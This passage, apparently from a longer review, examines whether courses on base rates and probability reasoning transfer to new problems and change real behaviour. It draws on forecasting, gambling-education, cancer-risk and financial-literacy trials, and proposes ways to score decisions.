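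## Whether the skill carries over to new kinds of problem

People who remember a course on test results will still rarely meet a problem set out the way the course presented it. A leaflet may cover another disease or leave out a number, and most everyday worries about risk aren't posed as questions. The course helps people only if they can apply what they learned in such cases.

### From a mammogram to a side effect

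Suppose a woman takes a short course that uses breast screening as its only example. Over the next year she meets four problems, each further from the lesson than the one before:

1. **Another disease.** A leaflet about a bowel cancer test gives the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. She only has to put new numbers into the same tree.
2. **A lie detector.** Her employer wants to test all 2,000 staff to find the 10 who are stealing. The machine catches 8 of the 10 but also accuses 10% of the 1,990 honest employees, which is 199 people. Only 8 of the 207 people who fail the test, or about 4%, are thieves. The calculation is the same as before, but she has to see that a thief corresponds to a woman with cancer.
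3. **A news story without a base rate.** A newspaper reports that a home test detects 95% of cases of a disease and wrongly alarms only 2% of healthy people. She has to notice that a number is missing and look it up. If 1 person in 100 has the disease, a positive result means a 32% chance of having it. If 1 in 10,000 has it, the chance is below 0.5%.
4. **A worry about a rare side effect.** She starts taking a new pill and reads that it occasionally damages the liver, and that 90% of people with the damage feel tired. She has felt tired all week. Suppose the damage affects 1 user in 10,000, and 20% of the other users also feel tired in any given week. Of 100,000 users, 9 are tired and have liver damage, while about 20,000 are tired and don't. Her chance of having the damage is about 1 in 2,200. But nobody has asked her to calculate anything, the leaflet gives only one of the three numbers,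 and she is frightened.

The bowel cancer test and the lie detector require near transfer, while the news story and the side effect require far transfer because nothing prompts the learner to use the method.

In most studies of base-rate courses, the only new problems are about another disease. A few studies use problems from outside medicine, such as lie detection or, in a German class for medical students, poisonous mushrooms. One gave students more complex problems involving a second test. None of the base-rate trials described so far left out the base rate to see whether anyone would ask for it.

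### Do students only learn to recognise a puzzle?

A sceptic could argue that these courses teach people to recognise one type of puzzle and little else:

1. The test problems look like the examples in the lesson. They usually state three percentages and ask for another one.
2. This resemblance tells students which method to use, so a correct answer shows only that they recognised the puzzle and remembered the steps.
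3. Everyday risks don't come set out like that.
4. People seldom think of a method when nothing in the situation points to it.
5. A high score after a course is therefore little evidence that people will use the method in everyday life.

The test problems resemble the lessons in a way that everyday risks don't. The mushroom question wasn't about medicine, but it still supplied three percentages right after a class on combining three percentages. Whether the skill carries over to everyday risks therefore depends on how much people need such a cue.

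People sometimes need a strong cue before they apply what they know about chance. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, asked people why a traveller who returns to a restaurant after an excellent first meal is usually disappointed. One good explanation is that the first meal was partly luck. Only 5% of college students who had never studied statistics at college gave this kind of answer. In another version, where the traveller couldn't read the menu and chose a dish by dropping a pencil on it, 50% did. Many of these students evidently understood luck well enough but didn't think of it without a cue like the pencil.

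Research on analogies also shows that setting matters. Bassok and Holyoak (1989) cite evidence that people transfer less of what they have learned when a new problem comes up in a very different context, including their expectations about the task. Someone who associates base rates with statistics lessons may not think of them in a pharmacy. But they also cite experiments in which several examples with different contents helped people see the structure the examples shared and so transfer what they had learned. A course that covered a lie detector and a doping test as well as a mammogram might therefore have prepared the woman better. If teaching can make people less dependent on cues, the sceptic's argument applies to some courses more than others.

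### Twenty-five minutes on the law of large numbers

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett taught people a different rule, the law of large numbers. It holds that a larger random sample is likely to give a better picture of the population it comes from. The rule is also why the nurse in the earlier example could learn so little about a drug's rare harms from 100 trouble-free patients.

Their first experiment tested 347 adults and high school students from New Jersey. Some read an explanation of the rule and watched an experimenter draw samples of gumballs from an urn. Others read three worked examples, and a third group did both, which took about 25 minutes. A fourth group read only a one-sentence definition with a brief example, and a fifth received no training.

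Everyone then wrote comments on a series of everyday problems. In one, a man plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. The researchers recorded whether each answer used a statistical idea and, if so, whether it used the idea well. Multiplying the share of answers that used a statistical idea by the share of those that used it well gives the share of all answers that used one well.

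| Training | Used a statistical idea | Used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 23% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 25% |
| Explanation and gumballs | 56% | 37% |
| Three worked examples | 54% | 35% |
| Both | 64% | 46% |

The full training doubled the share of good answers. The worked examples were all about things people can measure objectively, such as sporting results, but they helped just as much with problems about lotteries and about matters of taste, such as which college a student would like better. A second experiment with 166 undergraduates varied the subject of the examples. Trained students used statistical ideas in 72% to 81% of their answers, compared with 53% for untrained students, and they had no particular advantage on the kind of problem they had studied.

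These results count against the idea that people learn only how to solve a particular puzzle, but they hardly test whether people recognise when to use a rule. The test came straight after the lesson, and the researchers had told the trained participants that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems, so participants didn't have to think of the rule themselves. The hint can't explain the whole gain, since a definition of the rule and some encouragement to use it barely improved answers.

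People who have just learned a rule may also use it where it doesn't belong. Fong and colleagues checked for this with seven problems in which the sample was large enough. On four, training made no noticeable difference to how often people wrongly objected that the sample was too small. On the other three, about 16% of trained people and 10% of untrained people made this mistake.

Fong and colleagues deliberately left out problems that almost nobody solves without training, and they warn that brief lessons may not help with those. This seriously limits how far their findings apply to base-rate problems, because very few untaught people can work out a positive predictive value from percentages.

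### A telephone survey about sport

Their last experiment comes closer to everyday life. The researchers randomly picked 193 men from a statistics course with over 600 students at the University of Michigan. A caller phoned half of them in the first week of term and the other half in the last week to ask their opinions on sport. The caller didn't mention the course, and no student voiced a suspicion that the survey was connected to it.

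The caller asked why winners of baseball's Rookie of the Year, the award for the best new player, usually do worse in their second year. Many students suggested that success makes the players lazy. A statistical answer is that a player needs an unusually good year to win, and a more ordinary year is likely to follow. The caller also asked why the best batting average is around .450 two weeks into the season, though nobody has ever kept that up for a whole season. Extreme averages are more likely early on because players have batted only a few times.

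| Question | Statistical answer: first week | Statistical answer: last week | Good statistical answer: first week | Good statistical answer: last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rookie of the Year | 16% | 37% | 2% | 14% |
| Early batting averages | 50% | 70% | 12% | 35% |

(The shares of good answers again come from multiplying the published figures.)

The survey is good evidence against the claim that people never use a method without a cue. Because the researchers chose at random whom to call in which week, keener students can't account for the difference. But the survey had no comparison group outside the course, so it can't rule out that students improved a little just by being a term older.

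But the course had no effect on answers to two other questions, one about tie-breakers in squash and the other about a large study of married athletes. Fong and colleagues could not explain why. Even on the rookie question, 63% of the students at the end of a term of statistics didn't mention chance. The students were still taking the course, so the survey can't show what they would have said a year later.

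### A different subject after a delay

In *Immediate and delayed transfer of training effects in statistical reasoning* (1991), Fong and Nisbett taught students the law of large numbers with examples from either sport or ability testing, then gave them problems from both subjects. Students tested immediately did equally well on both. Students tested two weeks later retained what they had learned in the subject of their examples but lost some of it in the other subject, although they still did better there than untaught students.

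At best, most trials of base-rate courses test people on a new subject right after the course, which may make transfer look more durable than it is. The woman with the new pill would be using her training months later, in a situation unlike the examples in her course.

Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, replied that the gains were statistically significant but that most of the college students still didn't apply the training to the problems. Both sides can be right, because a rise from 16% to 37%, as in the telephone survey, is clear evidence that some people, but not most, transfer what they learn.

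Years of study seem to have larger effects. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, found that graduate training in psychology and medicine greatly improved reasoning about everyday events. According to the review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, students' statistical reasoning also improves between the first and last years of college, most of all in the social sciences. Part of the difference may come from who chooses these degrees. Long training doesn't guarantee skill with base rates, as the German doctors' answers to the mammography problem showed.

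### What the reviews found

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of teaching students to avoid common errors of judgement, with 10,941 participants in total. Across 41 of the trials, the average standardised effect was 0.26, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, the average taught student would do better than about 60% of untaught students.

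Even this modest figure may be too high. All 54 trials either had flaws that could have distorted their results or provided too little information to rule them out, and there were some signs that trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished. The representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, seemed to be one of the hardest errors to correct. It leads people to answer "construction worker" because a person is strong, and it often results in base-rate neglect. Swaryandini and colleagues leave open whether the benefits reach beyond the classroom.

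Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for lasting effects and for transfer. They included only studies that tested people at least two weeks after training or that measured transfer. Transfer tests had to involve real behaviour in a different, realistic situation, and participants could not know that the test was connected with the training. All twelve studies that qualified measured retention, and one also measured transfer.

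Korteling and colleagues suspect that training often teaches people a "trick" for one kind of task without changing how they think. They argue that if training did change how people think, more studies would have shown transfer. But hardly anyone had tested for transfer, so the shortage of such studies isn't evidence that it fails. A trick would also be enough for reading test results, as long as people used it whenever it applied.

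The review's relevance to rare harms is limited too. Eleven of the 12 studies tested games or videos, mostly on the same few biases, and none taught people to calculate a positive predictive value. Korteling and colleagues also excluded Fong and Nisbett's work because it dealt with improving reasoning in general rather than with a named bias.

The twelfth study, *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, did include base-rate neglect. It compared Hungarian university students who attended three-hour training sessions with an untrained group. One method explained each error and how to avoid it. The other taught students to recognize what different situations involving the same error have in common, an approach that follows from the research on analogies. Korteling and colleagues report that, four weeks later, training in analogies had improved the combined score for four statistical errors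 but had no reliable effect on base-rate neglect or any other single error. Of the students trained with analogies on the statistical errors, 58% said they remembered deciding something differently because of the training, compared with 32% of those who had only had the errors explained. This is encouraging, but people who enjoyed a course may also be more likely to credit it for their decisions.

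### A business case nobody had announced

The one study of transfer that met Korteling's standard took place at a French business school. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, studied confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Students played a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes. After each episode, experts in the game explained the bias, and players received feedback on their decisions and did practice problems.

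In one of their ordinary classes, the students also had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. The potential winnings favoured racing. One graph showed engine failures at different temperatures and another showed races without failures, and students had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail. A student who looked only at the failures would miss this, much like a reader who ignores a denominator. Different teachers ran the game and the class, and nobody told the students that the two were connected.

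Of the 108 students who hadn't yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, the worse option, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The original abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reported that trained students were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, but the current abstract on the publisher's site gives 19%. The lower figure is correct, because the drop of 13.4 percentage points is 19% of 72.2%.

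In absolute terms, about 13 more students in every 100 made the better decision. In their review, Korteling and colleagues mistook the corrected 19%, which is a relative figure, for the share of students who showed transfer, and called that share low.

The students chose their own training sessions rather than being randomly assigned, so those who played the game early may have been better decision-makers to begin with. They scored a little higher on a test of careful thinking, although neither that score nor their grades predicted the decision to race. The difference in decisions to race also persisted among students who played within a few days of the class, before or after it. These students should have been more alike, but the narrowest comparison included only about 14 who hadn't yet played.

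It is less clear why the game worked. Sellier and colleagues found that trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not reliably more arguments against it. They also didn't use the temperature more in their reasoning, although it was the decisive evidence, and they were less confident in their decisions. To test whether the game had simply made students more cautious, Sellier and colleagues adjusted for confidence, and the effect remained, though only just. A better test would add a second case, in which the bold choice was the right one.

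Among the trained students, 63.2% of the 57 who had played the game more than six weeks before the class chose to race, compared with 56.8% of those who had played it in the 11 days before the class. This difference was not reliable, but the group of 57 was too small to rule out some fading of the training's effect.

### National risk analysts

Governments rely on specialists to estimate the chances of floods, pandemics and nuclear accidents. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested more than half of these specialists in one European country, along with master's students on risk-related courses. The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture and a group exercise on the racing case that the French study had used as its test.

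The 56 analysts and 116 students who completed the questionnaires showed less confirmation bias after the training than before it. The improvement was similar in both groups, and similar for questions about national risks and questions about unrelated matters. The analysts were less biased than the students throughout, but even after training they gave biased answers to at least a third of the questions.

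This is weaker evidence of transfer than the French study. Everyone took the training, so practice could explain part of the improvement, even though Heerma van Voss and colleagues used different versions of the questions before and after. The second questionnaire came straight after the training and contained the same types of problem as the first. The questions also tested how people check a hypothesis, not how they estimate the chance of a disaster. An analyst could get much better at looking for contrary evidence and still be unable to tell a 1 in 1,000 flood from a 1 in 100,000 one.

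### Forecasting real events

The best evidence that teaching about base rates can carry over to new problems comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting team. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers took part in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. They estimated the chances of political and economic events, often months ahead, and the researchers scored their estimates against what happened.

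The researchers assigned some of the volunteers at random to a short course in probability. One of its main lessons was to begin with a comparison group. Suppose the question is whether a certain government will fall within six months. If 4 of 50 similar governments fell within six months of reaching the same point, a forecaster should start at 8% and then adjust for how this government differs from the others.

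The questions didn't supply such figures, so forecasters had to decide which governments were similar and look up what had happened to them. In this respect, the task was like the news story without a base rate, and much harder than the usual test problem.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that the course took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, trained ones would average about 0.18 to 0.19.

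The gain was small, but it came from a very short course and held up on real questions about many subjects. It is less certain how much of the gain came from teaching base rates, because the course also taught other techniques, such as averaging several estimates. The volunteers were keen and well educated, and they knew that someone was scoring their forecasts. People who read a leaflet at home have no such reminder to think about probabilities.

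Few of the questions concerned very small probabilities, and skill in judging them would hardly have affected the scores. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1 in 100,000 scores even closer to zero. The outcomes wouldn't show which forecast was better either. Across 500 events, the probability that none happens is 99.5% if each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and still 61% if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

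## Whether better reasoning changes real decisions

People may judge a risk correctly and still act as before. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters only had to give accurate probabilities, but most people who learn about a risk also have to decide what to do about it. Gambling is a useful test of whether better reasoning changes behaviour, because the odds are fixed and gamblers face much the same decision repeatedly.

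### A statistics course built on gambling

Williams and Connolly (2006), in *Does learning about the mathematics of gambling change gambling behavior?*, followed 470 students at the University of Lethbridge in Canada. An introductory statistics course that taught probability largely through gambling was taken by 198 of them. Five of the ten probability lectures dealt only with gambling, and students tried roulette, craps or blackjack in four of the thirteen lab sessions. They also had a book about the odds and a lecture on common fallacies, such as the belief that a win is due after a run of losses. Another 134 students took the statistics course with general examples, and 138 took history or sociology.

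The main lesson was that players lose money on casino games in the long run. For example, a $1 bet on red in American roulette wins on 18 of the 38 numbers and loses on the other 20, for an average loss of about 5 cents per spin.

Six months after the term-long statistics course ended, students taught with gambling examples were better at calculating gambling odds than they had been at the start, and less prone to fallacies. Students taught with general examples were no better at calculating gambling odds than before the course.

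The better reasoning made no visible difference to how much the students gambled.

| | Taught through gambling | Taught with general examples | Not taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambled in the past six months, before | 74% | 75% | 62% |
| Gambled in the past six months, at follow-up | 74% | 77% | 66% |
| Problem gamblers, before | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Problem gamblers, at follow-up | 14% | 7% | 3% |

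None of these changes was statistically reliable. The course had no reliable effect on how much time or money students spent gambling, and it did not make them think worse of gambling. Among the students taught through gambling, those whose attitudes became more negative tended to spend less time gambling afterward, while those whose calculations improved most did not.

The study has several weaknesses. Williams and Connolly compared whole classes rather than assigning students at random, and students who were interested in gambling began to choose the class that taught it. If those students would otherwise have gambled more over time, the comparison could hide a real benefit. However, the results were the same when they used only the first of the three gambling classes. A quarter of all students also didn't complete the final questionnaire.

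The study's biggest weakness is that most students gambled too little to cut back much. In the six months before the course, the median student spent an hour and a half and $1 on gambling. If that dollar went on a lottery that pays out half of what it takes in, the average loss was 50 cents. A student could understand this and still think the ticket was worth buying.

The 40 problem gamblers in the study had more gambling to cut back on. Their gambling didn't reliably change either, but the group was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

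### Roulette in the laboratory

Random assignment removes the problem of students choosing their own class. In *Impact of warning and brief intervention messages on knowledge of gambling risk*, Steenbergh, Whelan and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 101 college-age people to receive a warning about gambling, the warning plus advice on setting limits and on irrational beliefs, or a video about the history of gambling. Everyone then played roulette on a computer. Those who had received either message knew more about the risks, but they didn't gamble differently.

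A similar experiment had a better result. Floyd, Whelan and Meyers (2006), in *Use of warning messages to modify gambling beliefs and behavior*, gave half of 120 students a lesson on gamblers' irrational beliefs, then showed them short messages about those beliefs while they played. The other half learned about the history of roulette and saw no messages. The first group took fewer risks. However, the students were playing with imaginary money, which they could exchange for raffle tickets at the end. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the messages.

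### Training people who gamble every week

In *Training gamblers to re-think their gambling choices* (2020), Armstrong, Rockloff and colleagues suggested that the Lethbridge course had failed partly because its students had little reason to change. They therefore recruited Americans who gambled at least weekly and said gambling had harmed them. Nearly half of the 94 people in the final sample met the criteria for problem gambling.

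The researchers randomly assigned these people to one of two sets of online questions. The trained group answered ten questions about gambling fallacies in each session and got an explanation after every answer. The comparison group answered gambling trivia without feedback. Five weeks after the start, both groups reported how much they had gambled in the past week.

Armstrong and colleagues report in their abstract that training reduced the time people spent gambling, but this compares the trained group with its own earlier answers. Weekly gambling time fell by an average of 66 minutes in the trained group and 15 minutes in the other group. People's gambling varied so much from week to week that a gap this large could easily arise by chance. The amount of money spent didn't change reliably in either group.

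Even so, the trial doesn't rule out a benefit. It was small, and gamblers are bad at remembering what they have spent. Some also count everything they stake, while others count only what they lose. Armstrong and colleagues suggest using loyalty-card records to measure spending in future.

One of the training questions also shows why correct beliefs about odds needn't lead to smaller bets. The question is how someone with $100 could best try to double it in a casino, and the right answer is to stake everything at once. On the American wheel, a single $100 bet on red succeeds 47% of the time. Betting $10 at a time until the money has doubled or run out succeeds only 26% of the time, because each extra spin gives the casino another chance to profit.

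Lessons for younger people have had similar results. Williams, Connolly and colleagues (2003), in *Prevention of Problem Gambling*, describe a three-session programme in which 289 high school students in Quebec learned about gambling and ways of coping. Six months later, neither their attitudes nor their behaviour had changed significantly. Keen, Anjoul and Blaszczynski (2019), in *How learning misconceptions can improve outcomes and youth engagement with gambling education*, cite three reviews of programmes for adolescents and young adults. Knowledge often improved and misconceptions often declined, but behaviour rarely changed.

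### What changes health decisions

The largest body of evidence on health is about how to present numbers rather than how to teach people about risk. For the Making Numbers Meaningful review, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, collected 161 articles that compared ways of presenting a single probability, such as the chance of a side effect, to patients or other members of the public.

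Ancker and colleagues conclude that the evidence for changing people's perceptions is far stronger than the evidence for changing what they do or intend to do, partly because researchers have studied perceptions much more. The review includes 282 findings about how large or worrying a probability seemed, but only 67 about behaviour and intentions combined. Most of those 67 relied on self-reports, and many studies measured only short-term responses. The weaker evidence therefore does not show that behaviour stays the same.

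In their abstract, Ancker and colleagues list three formats with moderate to strong evidence of influencing intentions: writing a chance as "1 in X", adding an anecdote, and describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. In their detailed results, they also rate the evidence for verbal labels as strong. People are less willing to take a drug if a leaflet calls its side effects "rare" than if it says they affect 0.1% of users, presumably because they take "rare" to mean more common than 1 in 1,000.

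A message can change people's decisions without making them better informed about the size of a risk. If 2 in 100 people get a headache from a drug, a story about a man who got one can put readers off the drug, even though the figure is the same. A communicator who wanted only to change behaviour could do so without improving anyone's reasoning, and might even make it worse.

### Telling people their risk of cancer

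*A randomised controlled trial of the effect of providing online risk information* (Masson, Mills and colleagues, 2020) tested what people do when they learn their own risk. The researchers randomly assigned 1,018 British adults to four groups. Everyone could read advice on six habits, including smoking, drinking and exercise. People in three of the groups also saw their estimated risk of getting one of five preventable cancers within ten years, shown as a bar chart, a picture made of icons or a verbal scale.

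Beforehand, the median guess was 25%, while the median estimate from the researchers' formula was 0.83%. About a fifth of participants said 50%, which may have meant "I don't know".

The icons helped most at first. The share of people whose guess was within 5 percentage points of the estimate rose from 19% to 49% among those who saw the icons, but fell slightly among those who saw only the advice. This standard is lenient, since someone whose risk was 0.8% could answer 5% and still count as accurate. Only people who were better with numbers improved. Three months later, the groups no longer differed reliably in accuracy.

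The risk information also had no measurable effect on habits after three months. People who saw it had been slightly keener to eat more fruit and vegetables and less processed meat, but they didn't make these changes any more than the group given only the advice. Sixty per cent of participants hadn't opened any of the six pages of advice, so many may not have learned what to change.

Accurate information wouldn't necessarily have made participants healthier, because it can make a healthy lifestyle look less beneficial. The median participant's risk was 1.2 times that of a similar person who followed all the advice. At that ratio, someone with a 0.83% risk could reduce it to about 0.69% by following all the advice, which would prevent one of these cancers for roughly every 700 people over ten years. Someone who believed their risk was 25% would expect the same relative reduction to prevent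 one for every 24 people, a benefit 30 times larger.

Masson and colleagues had a reason to expect people to become more careful after learning that they had overestimated their risk, since those who greatly overestimate it may feel that healthy living is pointless. They also considered whether the information might reassure people into bad habits, but found no sign of this. The ten-year figure leaves out a good deal of the benefit of exercise and not smoking, which protect against heart disease and cancers that appear later. But researchers who expect everyone to become more careful after hearing that they have been too worried need to explain why.

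### A course about money

The same problem arises in financial education, where researchers have tested it on a much larger scale. In *Psychological mechanisms linking a financial-literacy curriculum to scenario-based financial decision quality*, Yu and Zhang (2026) studied 320 first-year students at a Chinese vocational college. Two classes had twelve hours of lessons on topics such as compound interest, risk and debt, while two others spent the same time on career development.

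To measure the quality of decisions, Yu and Zhang gave the students five imaginary financial choices and marked each as good or bad by rules they had set in advance. The table gives the estimated effects of the lessons in standard deviations.

| | Just after the course | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Financial knowledge | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Quality of decisions | 0.48 | 0.14 |

The effects at six months were too small to distinguish from zero. The earlier effects are also doubtful, because the researchers assigned whole classes rather than individual students. There are only six ways to choose two classes out of four, so even the strongest possible result could have arisen by chance one time in three. Students in the same class share teachers, friends and timetables, so four classes are too few to show whether the lessons or something else about a class made the difference.

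Yu and Zhang acknowledge that one of them taught all the lessons, that the imaginary choices resembled what the course had covered, and that their first estimates were suspiciously large. For comparison, they cite a meta-analysis of 76 randomised experiments with more than 160,000 participants, in which financial education improved knowledge by an average of about 0.20 standard deviations and behaviour by about 0.10.

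An effect of 0.10 would put the average taught person ahead of 54% of untaught people. That is small, but it is better evidence that teaching can change behaviour than any single classroom trial provides. A trial of risk education would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of this size, even if it assigned people individually. The gambling trials found no change in behaviour, but they had far fewer people and could have missed an effect this small.

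### Why knowledge may not reach the decision

Several things could stop the woman who feels tired after starting a new pill from working out her chance of liver damage or acting on the answer.

Someone who has learned a method for reasoning about risk may not think to use it without a cue. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this happens to gamblers, who often know the relevant mathematics but fall back on emotion and rules of thumb when they play. Reminders at the moment of decision should therefore help, and they may have done so in a roulette experiment by Floyd and colleagues. But *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment with 40 students in which messages during play corrected mistaken beliefs but didn't change how the students gambled. In the randomised trial *Impact of Warning Pop-Up Messages on the Gambling Behavior,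 Craving, and Cognitions*, pop-up messages made no difference to gambling by the end of the session. Messages that asked players to reflect on their own gambling did reduce playing time later, but only among people who bet on sport or horses.

Even if the patient thinks of the method, she may not have the numbers, because her leaflet gives only one of the three she needs. Missing numbers can't explain the gambling results, since the Lethbridge students could calculate the odds. The problem is likely to matter much more in medicine, where the packet seldom gives a base rate.

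People may also care about something other than the odds. A patient kept awake by worry might find a blood test worth having for the peace of mind. Gamblers may enjoy the excitement or the company, and from a lesson on expected losses they learn only how much an evening they already enjoy costs. The Lethbridge results fit this explanation, because a change in attitude predicted a change in gambling time and a gain in skill did not. But attitude explained only 8% of the variation between students in how their gambling time changed.

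Habit, expense and effort are further obstacles. Someone who has bought a lottery ticket every Friday for ten years doesn't weigh the odds each time. A blood test might cost the woman a morning's pay, and most people in the cancer trial didn't even open a web page.

A simpler possibility is that the courses teach too little. Keen and colleagues suggest that the gains in knowledge may be too weak to affect behaviour, or that poor tests may exaggerate them. A lesson that people have mostly forgotten is unlikely to change their behaviour for long.

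People can overcome these obstacles. In the flood experiments, they bought more insurance when the long-term risk was on the screen as they chose. The French business students made better decisions on a case that nobody had linked to their training, though they had all the data they needed. The woman with the pill has neither the relevant figure in front of her nor all the data she needs.

### When behaviour should stay the same

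In many of these trials, a course counts as a success only if people gamble less, eat better or take more precautions. Keen and colleagues propose that gambling education, used alongside regulation and other protections, should aim for informed choice instead. By that standard, the course has not failed if someone understands the odds and still buys a lottery ticket.

The case for this view is strongest with small risks. Suppose a £20 valve would prevent a burst pipe that would otherwise cause £10,000 of damage. If money is all that matters, the valve is worth buying when the chance of a burst during its lifetime is more than 20 in 10,000, or 1 in 500. Four homeowners, whose houses have different pipes, learn to judge their own risk correctly:

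| | Believed risk | True risk | Buys before the course | Buys after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | No | No |
| Ben | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | No |
| Carla | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 200 | No | Yes |
| David | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 | Yes | Yes |

After the course, all four make the right choice. Ben has stopped wasting £20, and Carla has protected a house that needed it. A trial that counted only sales would show no effect, because two of the four buy the valve before the course and two buy it afterwards. Anna's estimate was a hundred times too high, but correcting it rightly did not change her decision, because both figures are below 1 in 500.

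The effect a course should have on precautions therefore depends on which mistakes people were making. If most of them underestimated a risk, as many homeowners do with floods, better reasoning should lead to more precautions. If most overestimated it, as in the cancer trial, better reasoning may rightly lead to fewer. Users of the pandemic website who had overestimated the risk became no more willing to go out, which is a disappointing result for a course in risk literacy, though it would be a good one for a campaign to promote caution.

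The danger in arguing that behaviour needn't change is that no course can fail if change and no change both count as success. The argument also works badly for people who say their own choices harm them. The gamblers recruited by Armstrong and colleagues had all said that gambling was hurting them, and it would be perverse to treat their continued losses as a well-informed preference. Anyone who makes this argument must therefore say in advance what would count as a bad decision.

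### Scoring the decision

Decisions are easiest to score when one option is worse for everyone. Some roulette wheels have one zero and others have two, but they pay the same prizes. A bet on red loses an average of 2.7% of the stake on a single-zero wheel and 5.3% on a double-zero wheel. People may reasonably disagree about whether to play roulette, but anyone who plays to win should prefer the single-zero wheel when both are available. Researchers could therefore test whether a course leads gamblers to choose better bets, even if they play as often as before. Williams and Connolly looked at the time and money students spent on each type of gambling, but not at the bets they chose within a game.

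For most health decisions, a good score for people's choices has to depend on what each person wants. The pills in the statin trial would help about 1 person in 56 over ten years. Before any teaching, researchers could ask participants what chance of benefiting would make a daily pill worthwhile. Someone who would take the pill for a 1 in 100 chance should accept it, while someone who would need a 1 in 20 chance should refuse. The score would be the share of people whose choice matched their own answer. Researchers have to ask the question first because people who have already chosen may adjust their stated wishes to fit. People who struggle with numbers may also find the question hard and give an answer that means little to them.

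A third test is whether people make the same choice however a risk is presented, as they should if they understand it. This test doesn't require knowing what they want. In the statin trial, about 20 percentage points more people chose the pills when shown the relative figure than when shown the absolute figures. A course that taught people to convert between the two should shrink that gap. The same test could be run with flood insurance by giving some people the yearly risk and others the 30-year risk. The trials of risk-literacy courses described so far didn't measure this, although it would be inexpensive to do and a smaller gap would be hard to mistake for the effect of persuasion.

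Researchers could also vary the size of the risk. After a good course, people should take a precaution more often than before when the risk is 1 in 100, and less often when it is 1 in 100,000. A frightening leaflet would increase precautions in both cases. This comparison would be especially useful for rare harms, because it tests whether people treat two small probabilities differently when they make decisions, not only when they answer a quiz.

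All of these tests are easiest to run with imaginary choices, but Yu and Zhang's course gives reason for caution about relying on such choices. Their students may have done well at first because the scenarios resembled the lessons. A stronger trial would use small real stakes, leave several months between the course and the choice, and not tell participants that the two were connected.

Counting actual harms would be the most direct measure, but it is rarely practical. Suppose a precaution halves a risk of 1 in 1,000, and everyone who takes a course adopts it while nobody else does. With 10,000 people in each group, researchers would expect 5 harms among those who took the course and 10 among those who didn't. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, so the count wouldn't show that the course had worked.
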